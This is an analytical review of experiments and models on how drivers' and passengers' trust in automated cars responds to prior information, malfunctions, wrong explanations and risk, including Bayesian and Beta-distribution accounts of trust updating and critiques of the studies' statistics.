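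By the end, the mental models of all three groups had moved towards that of the correctly informed group, and problems that drivers had heard about but never encountered tended to drop out of those models. Trust kept falling in the idealised group even as its members came to understand the system better. The thesis attributes this to the mental effort of correcting a wrong model. Another possibility is that drivers felt misled and began to wonder what else the description had left out. If so, trust would also depend on the source of the information, and a dealer who promised too much might damage it more than one who said nothing.

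The drivers' behaviour changed as well. They did a visual task during each drive, and the researchers counted how often they completed it, assuming that alert drivers would pause when trouble was likely. Correctly informed drivers completed the task less often as they approached a potentially difficult situation. Drivers given the idealised description began to do so only on later drives, after they had encountered such a situation once. Warnings about problems that never happened no longer affected drivers' attention by the second drive.

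The overcritical group is the closest parallel to passengers who have read alarming reports about robotaxis, and its results favour experience over prior beliefs as a source of trust. Exaggerated pessimism lowered the group's trust at first, but the effect wore off over three drives. However, these drivers had to use the system, whereas a nervous resident of San Francisco can avoid robotaxis for years. They had also read partly false information about the system's limits, describing particular situations that cruise control would mishandle. None of the three descriptions covered how often such cars crash.

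Another simulator experiment tested whether warning people about a malfunction in advance could protect their trust when it happened. The 47 participants played a game on a tablet while a Level 3 car overtook by itself on a motorway. The researchers had told some of them that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could disrupt the sensors, and that the car would then go into a safe mode, signalling, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode in case of a malfunction. Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of each group. The table shows trust on a seven-point scale just before and just after the halfway point, and at the next measurement.

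| Forewarned | Malfunction | People | Before | Just after | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Yes | Yes | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No | No | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Yes | No | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Trust fell by 0.47 points after an unexplained malfunction and by 0.08 after a forewarned one. The researchers concluded that the forewarning had prevented the decline. They based this on separate tests of each group for a dip followed by a recovery, which found a significant dip among the people without a warning (p = .039) but not among those with one (p = .199). A significant result in one small group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ, and the paper reports no test of the difference between the two falls.

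The published figures allow an approximate test. If the dip is the average of the earlier and later ratings minus the rating just after the malfunction, it was about 0.45 points without a warning and 0.12 with one. The difference of 0.33 has a standard error of roughly 0.21, which gives a p-value of around .14. A difference this large could well arise by chance with 11 people in one group and 12 in the other.

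The pattern looks somewhat stronger in comparison with the participants whose car worked perfectly. Trust also fell by 0.12 points among those who received the warning but had no malfunction, perhaps because the researchers asked more questions at that point, which prompted people to judge the car more critically. A forewarned malfunction therefore lowered trust no more than a perfect drive did, while an unexplained one lowered it by 0.58 points more than a perfect drive. However, the groups are very small, and the trust of everyone who saw a malfunction was close to its earlier level by the next measurement.

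Another difficulty is that the forewarned participants experienced a malfunction and the safe mode in a trial run, which the others did not, so the warning combined information with experience. Practice alone was probably not enough to preserve trust, because drivers in the same team's earlier experiment had rehearsed a malfunction without hearing a reason for it and still lost trust when one occurred. However, the two experiments used different samples. A cleaner experiment would give one group the explanation, another the rehearsal and a third both.

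Before the main drive, average trust was 5.19 among people who had been warned about the malfunctions and 5.33 among those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .630). By contrast, in a simulator study with 56 drivers, Khastgir and colleagues found that participants trusted the system more when they knew its true capabilities and limitations than when they knew nothing about it. The researchers draw on Lee and See's idea of a "good failure", one that drivers can predict and therefore prepare for.

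Khastgir and colleagues also tested a more capable and a less capable system, and once drivers knew what each could do, they trusted both about equally. This is odd for an intervention meant to calibrate trust, since drivers should trust the more capable system more. Perhaps drivers who know exactly when to step in can get what they need from a limited system, and they were rating how well they could work with it. But the information may also have made both systems seem better documented and more professional, largely regardless of their limits.

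Bayes' rule shows why a specific warning might protect the trust of a perfectly reasonable driver. Suppose Ruth borrows a Level 3 car. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is sound and a 10% chance that it is seriously defective, and then it stops itself at the side of the motorway. If she assumes that a defective car would do this on 10% of drives and a sound one on only 1%, the odds that her car is sound fall from 9 to 1 to

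(9 × 0.01) : (1 × 0.10) = 0.9 : 1

which is a probability of 47%. Now suppose someone has told her that glare can make even a sound car stop, and she puts the chance of that at 8% per drive. The odds become 7.2 to 1 after the same event, and she is still 88% confident in the car.

Suppose a crash statistic instead lowers Ruth's initial confidence to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, but gives her no reason to expect that a sound car might stop itself. After the stop, the odds are 0.3 to 1 and her confidence is 23%. All these numbers are invented, and real people do not update their beliefs so neatly, but the direction of the effects does not depend on the exact values. A general belief that automated cars are dangerous lowers a person's confidence both before and after an error. Knowing about a particular limit makes the error less surprising, so it reduces confidence less.

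The same distinction applies to Avetisyan and colleagues' suggestion that earlier risk information might soften the impact of errors. Their high-risk script contained crash and injury rates but gave viewers no reason to expect that a car might hesitate at a closed lane and block the road, so there was little reason to think it would make that error easier to forgive. The experiments by Beggiato's team and those on forewarned malfunctions used information about the specific problems drivers would meet. To test the suggestion properly with the construction-zone clip, researchers would have to tell some viewers beforehand that lane closures can confuse an automated car, and why.

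## How trust changes when drivers see the system work or fail

Avetisyan and colleagues compared one ride that went badly with one that went well. Drivers can have several other kinds of experience with an automated car, each affecting trust differently. Suppose Ruth takes her borrowed Level 3 car on a long trip. It drives faultlessly for half an hour, then issues a take-over request as it approaches roadworks, which the manual lists as a limit of the system. Later it malfunctions and stops at the side of the motorway. In the next town it brakes correctly for a pedestrian, but the display wrongly explains that it braked for a cyclist. On the way home it starts following a lorry too closely without warning her, a silent failure that Ruth may miss if she is watching a film.

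A driver who has read the manual has little reason to trust the car less after a take-over request at a known limit, because the car is working as designed, but a malfunction does give a reason. A wrong explanation from the car doesn't change how it drives, but it may suggest that the car has misidentified what is in front of it. A failure can lower trust directly only if the driver sees it, so a silent failure can be very dangerous and still not affect the trust of a driver who doesn't notice it.

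### Faultless driving, take-over requests and malfunctions

The team that studied forewarned malfunctions had earlier tracked the trust of 31 drivers through a simulated motorway drive. The set-up was much the same as in the later experiment, and the tablet game was Tetris. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres to ask about trust. Every driver received a take-over request early in the drive and another near the end. For 16 of them, the car also malfunctioned halfway through and stopped at the side of the road. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale.

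| Point in the drive | Drivers with a malfunction | Drivers without |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.04 | 4.88 |
| Before the first take-over request | 5.53 | 5.51 |
| Just after it | 5.35 | 5.21 |
| Next rating | 5.69 | 5.33 |
| Halfway, just after any malfunction | 5.06 | 5.22 |
| Next rating | 5.74 | 5.49 |
| After the last overtaking manoeuvre | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| Just after the second take-over request | 5.80 | 5.12 |
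| End | 5.50 | 5.02 |

Trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the last overtaking manoeuvre among the drivers whose car never malfunctioned. The malfunction lowered trust from 5.69 to 5.06, but trust recovered to 5.74 by the next rating, after only one more faultless manoeuvre. Just before the second take-over request, the drivers who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car slightly more than the others, though the difference was not significant (p = .449).

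The malfunction probably reduced trust by slightly less than the measured 0.63 points. At the halfway point, the researchers used a longer version of the trust questionnaire and added questions about the car's reliability and competence. Trust also fell then, by 0.11 points, among drivers who had experienced no malfunction. Subtracting this leaves a fall of about 0.52 points due to the malfunction.

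The take-over requests had a less predictable effect. Average trust across all 31 drivers fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request, then returned to 5.52. It fell again after the second request and was still falling at the final rating. So the drivers regained their trust quickly after a malfunction but not after a request made in normal operation. Perhaps a second request made the car seem to need help too often. The final rating used the longer questionnaire, which may explain part of the continued fall.

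Ratings taken only before and after the drive would have missed the dip and recovery in between. Mishler and Chen (2020) made the same point in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*. They tracked trust over seven drives and placed the critical event in the fourth so that they could observe both the decline and the repair.

### Rain, swerving and money

Ebinger and colleagues also recorded what drivers did as their trust changed. Their 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. Each made three simulator drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 kilometres of motorway, and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the Level 3 car drove. The researchers asked participants over an intercom eight times per drive to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7.

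On the first drive the weather was sunny and the car drove reliably. On the second it rained heavily and visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. To make up for the lack of real danger in a simulator, the researchers also told participants that half their payment depended on how well this drive went, although everyone later received the full amount.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
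|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Drivers rated their trust 1.95 points lower on the high-risk drive, a difference close to the 1.85-point effect of the clips in Avetisyan and colleagues' experiment. They also relied on the car less.

Ebinger and colleagues attribute these differences to risk, but the weather, the car's behaviour and the money all changed together. Rain makes a motorway more dangerous for any driver, whereas a swerve is something the automation does, and many drivers would see it as a sign of poor lane-keeping. The researchers reasonably included swerves because they suggest that a worse one might follow, but the "risk" in this experiment therefore consisted partly of bad driving by the car. The result is evidence about the car's performance if the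 swerves caused most of the differences, and about danger and stakes if the rain or the money did. Separating these explanations would take further drives, some with rain but no swerves and others with swerves in good weather.

Every participant also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order can only have worked against their finding, because trust usually grows with use and so should have been higher on the second drive. This is a fair point about familiarity, but the participants had just watched the car hold its lane perfectly for a quarter of an hour, which may have made the swerves look worse than they would have to someone starting in the rain.

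In the third drive, which tested failures, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened within the first ten kilometres for half of the participants and in the last third of the drive for the others. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. A rating of 5, for example, would fall to about 3.5 after an early failure and 3.3 after a late one.

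Ebinger and colleagues expected early failures to reduce trust more, because drivers who have used a system for longer should understand it better and so cope better when it fails. They found no significant difference (p = .629) and concluded that timing had no influence, but the data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from about 19 percentage points more trust lost after late failures to about 12 points more after early ones. The "early" failures were also not very early, since everyone had already completed two drives, although the researchers said that each drive used a different version of the system.

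In the early-failure group, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it fully recovered over the next two ratings. Drivers watched the road more when the car failed and returned to their videos about as quickly as they had looked up. The researchers tested recovery only in this group of 20. The late-failure group had little time to recover because its second swerve came about six kilometres before the end, or about three minutes at the 130 km/h speed limit.

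Earlier studies of other kinds of automation disagreed about whether early or late failures hurt trust more. One gave people a questionnaire at the end and found that late failures did, while another added up the changes in trust during the session and found that early failures did. Ebinger and colleagues suggest that both results came from how the studies measured trust. A final questionnaire mostly reflects recent events, and a running total includes the long recovery from an early failure but only part of the recovery from a late one, because the session ends first.

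### Danger from other traffic

A drive can feel dangerous even when the automation does nothing wrong. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) had 25 drivers supervise a Level 2 car in a simulator. Cars joining the motorway cut in 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead, and the traffic in front then braked gently, firmly or very hard. Each driver went through 20 such events in a single drive, about one a minute, and after each event rated its danger and their trust in the automation on ten-point scales.

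The movements of the other vehicles accounted for most of the variation that the researchers could explain. In their model, perceived risk depended on the logarithm of the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead. If this is the natural logarithm, halving the gap added about 1.7 points to perceived risk. Braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 2 added another 1.2. Trust depended on the shortest time to collision, the time the cars would have taken to collide if neither had changed speed. Trust was about 1.9 points lower when this time was two seconds rather than five. Averaged over the participants, perceived risk and trust had a strong negative correlation across the events (r = −0.92).

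Frightening events lowered trust for a moment, but the drive as a whole raised it. Average trust rose from 6.84 before the drive to 7.92 after it, and only two of the 25 drivers ended with less trust than they started with. One of the two had reported a crash after the gap in the tightest event shrank almost to nothing. The drivers were no more willing to hand over control than before, and they thought it more necessary to monitor the system (4.56, up from 2.96). This combination is sensible for a Level 2 car, which the driver must supervise.

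Given these results, the difference in perceived-risk ratings between the two clips in the 2025 experiment could come partly from the road scenes. A blocked lane in a construction zone may look more dangerous than a street with parked cars, however the automation performs.

### Wrong explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept the driving identical and changed only what the car told its passengers. Their 232 online participants watched simulated clips, 10 to 30 seconds long, of an automated car handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person saw nine situations in three versions. In one version, the car correctly explained what it was doing and why. In another, it gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, it also named the wrong action, for example announcing a merge while it was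 braking.

| Explanation | Confidence in the driving (0 to 10) | Chose to rely on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.84 | 16% |

Wrong explanations lowered participants' confidence in the car's driving even though the driving had not changed. This surprised the researchers, but the participants' inference may be reasonable. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have poor perception, and a passenger cannot tell whether the mistake lies in the cameras or only in the software that writes the message. Consistent with this, confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. However, participants saw each situation three times with different explanations, which drew their attention to the explanations and probably enlarged the effect.

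Participants also rated their general trust in automated vehicles before and after watching the clips, and it did not change significantly. People who started with more trust gave higher ratings throughout the session, although the clips changed ratings a great deal from one minute to the next. Initial trust correlated at 0.52 with average comfort and 0.51 with average confidence in the driving, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people in each average. Initial trust was a general attitude, however, and may have had little to do with beliefs about crashes.

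*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) distinguishes a failed manoeuvre, which affects what a passenger expects of the car's driving, from a wrong explanation, which affects what they expect of its advice. Kaufman and colleagues' participants seem to have let one expectation influence the other. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* also warns of the opposite error, in which a pleasant conversation after a driving failure restores acceptance before the driving has improved.

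### Failures the driver may miss

*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that a driver could overlook. A simulated Level 3 car kept a safe distance from the vehicle in front for a few minutes, then began to tailgate it. The 50 participants in the analysis each did four drives of about five minutes, with and without an on-screen warning to brake, and in light and heavy traffic. After each drive, they rated how much they understood the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

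This average was 4.66 out of 7 with a warning and 3.90 without. The warning raised it by about 1.1 points in light traffic and about half a point in heavy traffic. Participants therefore trusted a tailgating car more when it warned them about the failure. Some of the difference may come from the question about understanding, since a warning makes the system easier to understand whether or not people trust it more. Participants must also have noticed the failure quickly, because they had seen the car keep a proper distance in training and probably knew what to look for after one or two drives.

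Participants also answered 12 questions about automated driving in general before and after the session. Many of these questions were nearly identical to the ones Avetisyan and colleagues used to measure initial learned trust. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%. Ten of the 12 answers changed significantly, though two of these changes were negligible. The two sets of answers can be compared directly because, unlike in the 2025 experiment, the questions were the same both times.

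It is harder to say how much of the fall in trust came from the tailgating, because every participant experienced failures. An hour and a half in a modest simulator might itself have lowered their trust. The result also reflects how little chance drivers had to regain trust, since the car failed on every drive and the final questionnaire came after the last failure. In the study by He and colleagues, participants went through five times as many alarming moments, but their car handled nearly all of them and their trust rose.

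A failure that doesn't affect the driving may hardly change trust. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, exposed drivers in a Level 3 simulator to two problems with the car's screen. In one, the screen did not show the turn signals while the car was overtaking. In the other, it showed a message with the driver's name and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin. The car drove normally throughout. Trust on the STS-AD, the scale Avetisyan and colleagues used after their clips, did not differ significantly between these drives and one without any failure (p = .418).

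Nine drivers took control after the ransom demand, and one of them crashed about four seconds after the message appeared. Six took control after the turn signals failed, but only one of them reported noticing the failure, so the others probably had different reasons. In both cases, drivers who took control reported less trust than those who did not. Payre and colleagues concluded that the failures reduced trust, but the difference could equally mean that drivers who already trusted the car less were more likely to take over.

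### Why trust falls faster than it rises

The best measurements of how much trust rises and falls come from a memory task unrelated to driving. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on how the trial went, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

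On these figures, it takes about three successes to make up for one error. The long-run effect on trust also depends on how often errors happen. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, trust would rise over time with any aid that was right more than about 73% of the time. After the last trial, average trust was 57 with the least reliable aid and 82 with the most reliable.

An error can reasonably affect trust more than a success because it carries more information. In Ruth's case, one unexplained stop cut the odds that her borrowed car was sound from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1. A drive without a stop is nearly as likely with a defective car (90%) as with a sound one (99%), so it multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Ruth would need about 24 such drives to return to odds of 9 to 1.

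Ebinger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. They suggest that an unexpected failure immediately contradicts the driver's understanding of the system, and that trust can recover only after the driver has revised that understanding to account for the failure. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what drivers understood. The researchers also used this idea to predict that early failures would do more harm, and the results did not support that prediction.

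The consequences of an error also affect trust. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people who had first chosen correctly lost 5.0 points of trust when wrong advice led them to a wrong final answer, but only 3.7 when they ignored it and got the answer right. In Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues' (2020) study of a simulated car with a collision alarm and emergency braking, missed obstacles harmed the growth of trust more than false alarms did. The simulator failures that drivers recovered from quickly were nearly all harmless, and there is no reason to expect the same recovery after a crash.

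### What a fast recovery implies

Trust recovered much faster in the Tetris experiment than over Ruth's 24 drives. The malfunction may have somewhat reassured the drivers, since the car stopped safely and they had already rehearsed a malfunction in practice. Their ratings may also have reflected how the car was driving at that moment more than any settled view of it.

Trust ratings depend on when they are taken. Avetisyan and colleagues asked about trust straight after a ride full of errors, when it was probably near its lowest. Their 1.85-point effect is good evidence that errors have a strong immediate influence, but the effect might have been much smaller after a later, smooth ride in the same car. This weakens the claim that visible errors dominate trust. It does less damage to the broader claim that experience dominates trust, because further experience, this time of a car that worked,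 restored trust in these experiments.

After the malfunction, drivers' trust returned to roughly its earlier level, so at least one source of that trust had survived the error. That source could have been the faultless driving at the start, a general willingness to trust machines, or drivers' prior beliefs about automated cars. Yang and colleagues found that people's general willingness to trust machines still predicted their trust after 40 rounds of feedback. Someone who scored 10 points higher on it at the start ended with about 4.5 points more trust in the aid. The researchers in these experiments did not measure prior risk beliefs separately, so the contribution of those beliefs to the recovery is unknown.

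Drivers in a simulator also have to carry on after a failure, whereas a robotaxi passenger whose car has blocked a junction can take the bus next time. If mainly people who already thought robotaxis were dangerous give up, the same error would reduce their trust far more in the long run than it would for someone who books again the next day.

Trust that recovers after a failure is not always well calibrated. In the Tetris experiment, trust returned even though nobody repaired the car or explained the malfunction. Hawkins reports that a software fix failed to correct some of Waymo's mistakes. A passenger who has read that report has reason to stay cautious about the situations where those mistakes occur, even after a smooth trip along a different street.

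## What it means for one influence to outweigh another

If a passenger has read about Waymo's mistakes and stays a little cautious after a smooth trip, both what they read and the trip have affected their trust. Avetisyan and colleagues concluded that, in their experiment, people's immediate experience of the car's behaviour "outweighed" their prior beliefs about risk. Premise 5 of their argument is that comparing the effects of the clips and the information shows which influence weighs more. Whether the comparison shows this depends on what "outweigh" means, and the word has at least four plausible meanings here.

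### Four meanings of "outweigh"

Experience can outweigh prior belief in several senses. It may change trust more across the conditions a researcher chose to compare, or it may account for more of the variance in trust ratings, meaning how widely they spread around the average. It may also carry more weight when a person revises a belief, or its effect may last longer.

The 2025 experiment supports the claim about differences, since the clips moved average trust by 1.85 points and the information moved it by about a quarter of a point. It supports the claim about variance only for the mix of rides that participants watched. The published means and standard deviations imply that the choice of clip accounted for about 57% of the variance in trust ratings and the information for less than 1%. But half of these ratings followed a ride full of errors, a far higher share than would be expected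 from a commercial robotaxi. If only one ride in 50 went that badly and nothing else changed, the difference between good and bad rides would account for about 12% of the variance. A bad ride would still lower trust by 1.85 points on average, but most of the variation would come from other differences between passengers.

Published shares of variance can also mislead when they are shares of different totals. For perceived risk, η² is 0.548 for the clips and 0.017 for the information. The first figure leaves out stable differences between participants, and the second leaves out changes within each participant. As shares of all the variance in perceived risk, the clips account for about 24% and the information for about 1%.

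The experiment provides much less evidence about the other two meanings. To work out how much weight experience carries in revising a belief, researchers must know how firmly people held the belief beforehand, but participants were not asked this. There is also little evidence about how long the effects last, because participants rated each ride as soon as it ended. Some watched the error clip first, so their ratings of the next ride might have shown whether the errors still lowered their trust a quarter of an hour later, but the published results do not separate participants by viewing order.

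These meanings can give opposite answers because an influence with a modest initial effect can outlast one with a strong initial effect. The malfunction in the Tetris experiment had a clear immediate effect on trust, but the effect was gone by the next rating. The descriptions that Beggiato's drivers read were still affecting their trust on the third drive, up to six weeks later.

### Unequal doses

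Researchers who compare two influences must decide how much of each to give participants, and this choice can determine which one appears stronger. The printed scripts in the 2025 experiment contain fewer than a hundred words each, while the error clip lasted about 14 minutes. A milder error and a stronger warning might have reversed the ranking. For example, participants could have heard that a car had blocked a junction on three of its last ten trips, then watched it brake slightly late.

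The memory experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how easily such a reversal could happen. After 40 trials, each additional percentage point of reliability was associated with 1.32 more points of trust in the aid, and each additional point of general willingness to trust machines with 0.45 more. The researchers compared aids that were right between 70% and 90% of the time, a range that corresponds to a difference of about 26 points in trust. People one standard deviation above and below the average in willingness to trust machines would differ by about 12 points, so reliability seems to matter more. But if the researchers had compared aids that were right 85% and 90% of the time, reliability would have made a difference of less than 7 points, and the general attitude would have seemed to matter more.

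At the other extreme, *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* compares a robot that always succeeded in loosening rusty screws with one that always failed. Average trust was 6.0 after the successes and 2.69 after the failures. This difference is unsurprising, and the researchers made the comparison only to check that the robot's behaviour changed trust as intended.

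Dividing each difference by the typical standard deviation of the ratings puts these studies on a common scale, known as Cohen's d.

| Comparison | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Memory aid right 90% of the time or 80% | 0.5 |
| Memory aid right 90% of the time or 70% | 1.2 |
| Automated car without errors or with errors | 2.3 |
| Robot that always succeeded or always failed | 2.7 |

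By this measure, the clips of good and bad driving were a very strong manipulation, but the risk information was a strong one too. The published η² for initial learned trust implies that trust in the low-risk and high-risk groups differed by roughly 1.8 to 2.1 standard deviations just after the videos, nearly as much as it later differed between the clips. This weakens the objection that Avetisyan and colleagues compared weak information with a dramatic driving failure.

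Timing is the more serious inequality. Participants rated the driving immediately after watching it but at least 12 minutes after receiving the information, with one or both clips in between. The experiment therefore compared the full immediate effect of the driving with whatever remained of the information's effect. A fairer design would measure trust immediately after each influence and again after the same delay.

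### General beliefs and one particular ride

The scripts described automated vehicles in general, while participants used the STS-AD to rate their trust in the situation they had just seen. A reasonable person should therefore give the ride more weight than the scripts when answering.

Even at the crash rate in the high-risk script, a crash on any one short trip would be very unlikely, so a participant could believe the figures completely and still have almost no reason to rate a smooth ride lower.

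If the researchers had asked afterwards how dangerous automated vehicles are in general, the script would have been directly relevant and the clip would have been evidence from only one ride, so their order of importance might have been different. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, for example, ratings of the driving changed a great deal, but general trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly. General attitudes can still respond to experience, as they did in the tailgating study.

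The San Francisco passenger's decision about whether to book another robotaxi falls somewhere between these two questions. It depends on future rides with the same company, and one past ride and a published crash rate are both relevant to those.

### How much weight experience should carry

A simple model of belief revision gives "weight" an exact meaning. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible a person finds each value between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

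T = α/(α + β)

Each success adds an amount wₛ to α, and each failure adds an amount w_f to β. In the simplest version both amounts are 1, so α and β work like counts of successes and failures. Someone who starts at Beta(8, 2) has trust of 0.80, as if they had already seen eight successes and two failures. Someone who starts at Beta(4, 6) has trust of 0.40.

Suppose both then see an automated car handle 20 events, such as junctions, without a fault. Two other people see the same 20 events but start with beliefs ten times as strong.

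| Starting belief | Trust before | Trust after 20 faultless events |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Beta(40, 60) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The gap between the optimist and the pessimist shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13 when their beliefs are weak, but only to 0.33 when their beliefs are strong.

The weight of experience follows from the updating rule. Let n₀ = α₀ + β₀ be the strength of the starting belief, T₀ = α₀/n₀ the starting level of trust, n the number of events and s the number of successes. Then

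T = (α₀ + s)/(n₀ + n) = [n₀/(n₀ + n)] × T₀ + [n/(n₀ + n)] × (s/n)

The new level of trust is a weighted average of the starting level and the observed success rate, with experience given a weight of n/(n₀ + n). When n = 20, that weight is two thirds if prior beliefs are weak (n₀ = 10) and one sixth if they are strong (n₀ = 100). In this sense, experience outweighs prior belief only once n exceeds n₀.

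Two people with the same initial trust can therefore respond very differently to the same ride. Ruth has followed the news about automated cars for years, so her pessimism may resemble Beta(40, 60). A neighbour who read one alarming headline yesterday may be at Beta(4, 6). Both would give the same rating on a questionnaire that measures only how much they trust the car. Researchers could distinguish them by asking how sure they are of their beliefs, or by measuring how far a fixed amount of experience shifts those beliefs.

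This is a serious problem for Premise 5. Participants had held whatever belief the video gave them for only a few minutes. If that belief was weak, fifteen minutes of driving could easily outweigh it, while the same driving might hardly affect someone like Ruth.

The result also depends on what counts as an event. A passenger who starts at Beta(4, 6) ends a five-mile ride with trust of 0.45 if the whole ride is one event, but 0.80 if each of its 20 junctions counts separately. The model does not specify which is right, and passengers may count differently.

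As in the simpler equation for trust, the starting belief drops out in the long run. If a system succeeds with constant probability r, trust approaches

r·wₛ/[r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f]

which contains neither α₀ nor β₀. Guo and Yang use gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure in one illustration. With these gains, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.78. So even unlimited experience does not guarantee calibrated trust when a person counts failures more heavily than successes.

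Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who watched for threats with the help of simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its average prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model. The predictions used each person's own ratings from ten training trials and from every tenth trial afterwards, which kept them close to the actual ratings. Guo and Yang inferred people's starting beliefs from these trust ratings rather than asking them about risk. The experiment therefore supports the model as a description of how trust changes, but it doesn't show how strong prior risk beliefs are.

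### Where people depart from the model

Some people's trust hardly responds to performance. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. Experience had almost no influence on their trust, and an average across all participants would hide this.

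Failures usually affect trust more than successes, but the simplest version of the model already predicts part of this asymmetry. When the two gains are equal, a failure lowers trust T/(1 − T) times as much as a success raises it. At a trust level of 0.75, the ratio is three to one, about what Yang and colleagues observed in their memory task.

People's final trust levels are better evidence that they overweight failures. If successes and failures counted equally, trust in an aid that was right 70% of the time should approach 70 on a 100-point scale, but the average after 40 trials was 57. Counting each failure as 1.75 successes gives long-run levels of 57, 70 and 84 for the three aids in that experiment, close to the observed averages of 57, 74 and 82. The comparison is only rough because a trust rating isn't a probability and people's initial attitudes still had some influence after 40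 trials.

People also judge automation against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when participants had first chosen the wrong picture and by 1.2 when they had already chosen the right one. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect. A nervous driver might likewise give a car more credit for a difficult merge than a confident driver would.

The order of events may matter too. In the Beta model, an early success counts as much as a recent one. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025), which models drivers who receive route recommendations, instead assumes a recency-weighted average, citing earlier research on how people revise trust. If each new event has a weight of 10%, the starting belief keeps a weight of 0.9ⁿ after n events, which is 12% after 20 events and practically zero after 100. In the Beta model with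 n₀ = 10, it would have a weight of 33% after 20 events and 9% after 100.

A recency rule makes the effects of both prior beliefs and old experience fade faster. Later rides would weaken the effect of a ride in January, just as they would weaken the effect of an article read before it. Experience as a whole would dominate prior beliefs, but no particular experience would have a lasting effect.

*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) combines the two approaches in a Beta model of trust in route guidance that includes a forgetting factor and weights failures more heavily. The model's parameters are illustrative, not fitted to people's behaviour, so they can't show how quickly real drivers forget.

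### When the two influences interact

So far the comparison has assumed that the effect of each influence does not depend on the level of the other. If the effect of an error depends on what a person believes, or on how risky the situation is, neither influence has a single weight.

For example, in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) asked 86 younger and 52 older adults to read eight short stories about a person using a self-driving car. The stories varied in whether the car completed the trip or failed, whether the traffic or speed made the trip more or less risky, and whether the driver had a physical impairment. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the car in that scenario.

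The table shows average trust calculated from the published regression coefficients. One of these coefficients appears to be missing its minus sign, since one average would otherwise exceed 7.

| Driver | Car | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not impaired | Succeeded | 5.30 | 5.15 |
| Not impaired | Failed | 4.87 | 3.22 |
| Impaired | Succeeded | 5.26 | 5.08 |
| Impaired | Failed | 4.06 | 3.75 |

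For an unimpaired driver, higher risk lowered trust by 0.16 points when the car succeeded and by 1.65 when it failed. Failure lowered trust by 0.43 points at lower risk and by 1.93 at higher risk. Someone could therefore use the same data correctly to argue either that performance outweighs risk, by comparing 1.93 with 0.16, or that risk outweighs performance, by comparing 1.65 with 0.43.

The article is somewhat inconsistent about this pattern. Its follow-up tests show a significant effect of risk even when the car succeeded, but its summary calls that effect small or absent, which fits the coefficients better. Each combination of conditions also had only one story, so details of the plot may have affected the ratings. In one high-risk failure, for example, the car drove through a road closure and hit some cones, and a failure at motorway speed is probably more alarming in itself.

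"Risk" here means the traffic or speed in the story, so the study does not show that prior risk beliefs interact with errors. It does show that there may be no general answer to which of two influences matters more. The forewarning studies offer weaker evidence of a similar interaction for information about a system's limits. The 2025 experiment was too small to rule out a moderate interaction between information and driving.

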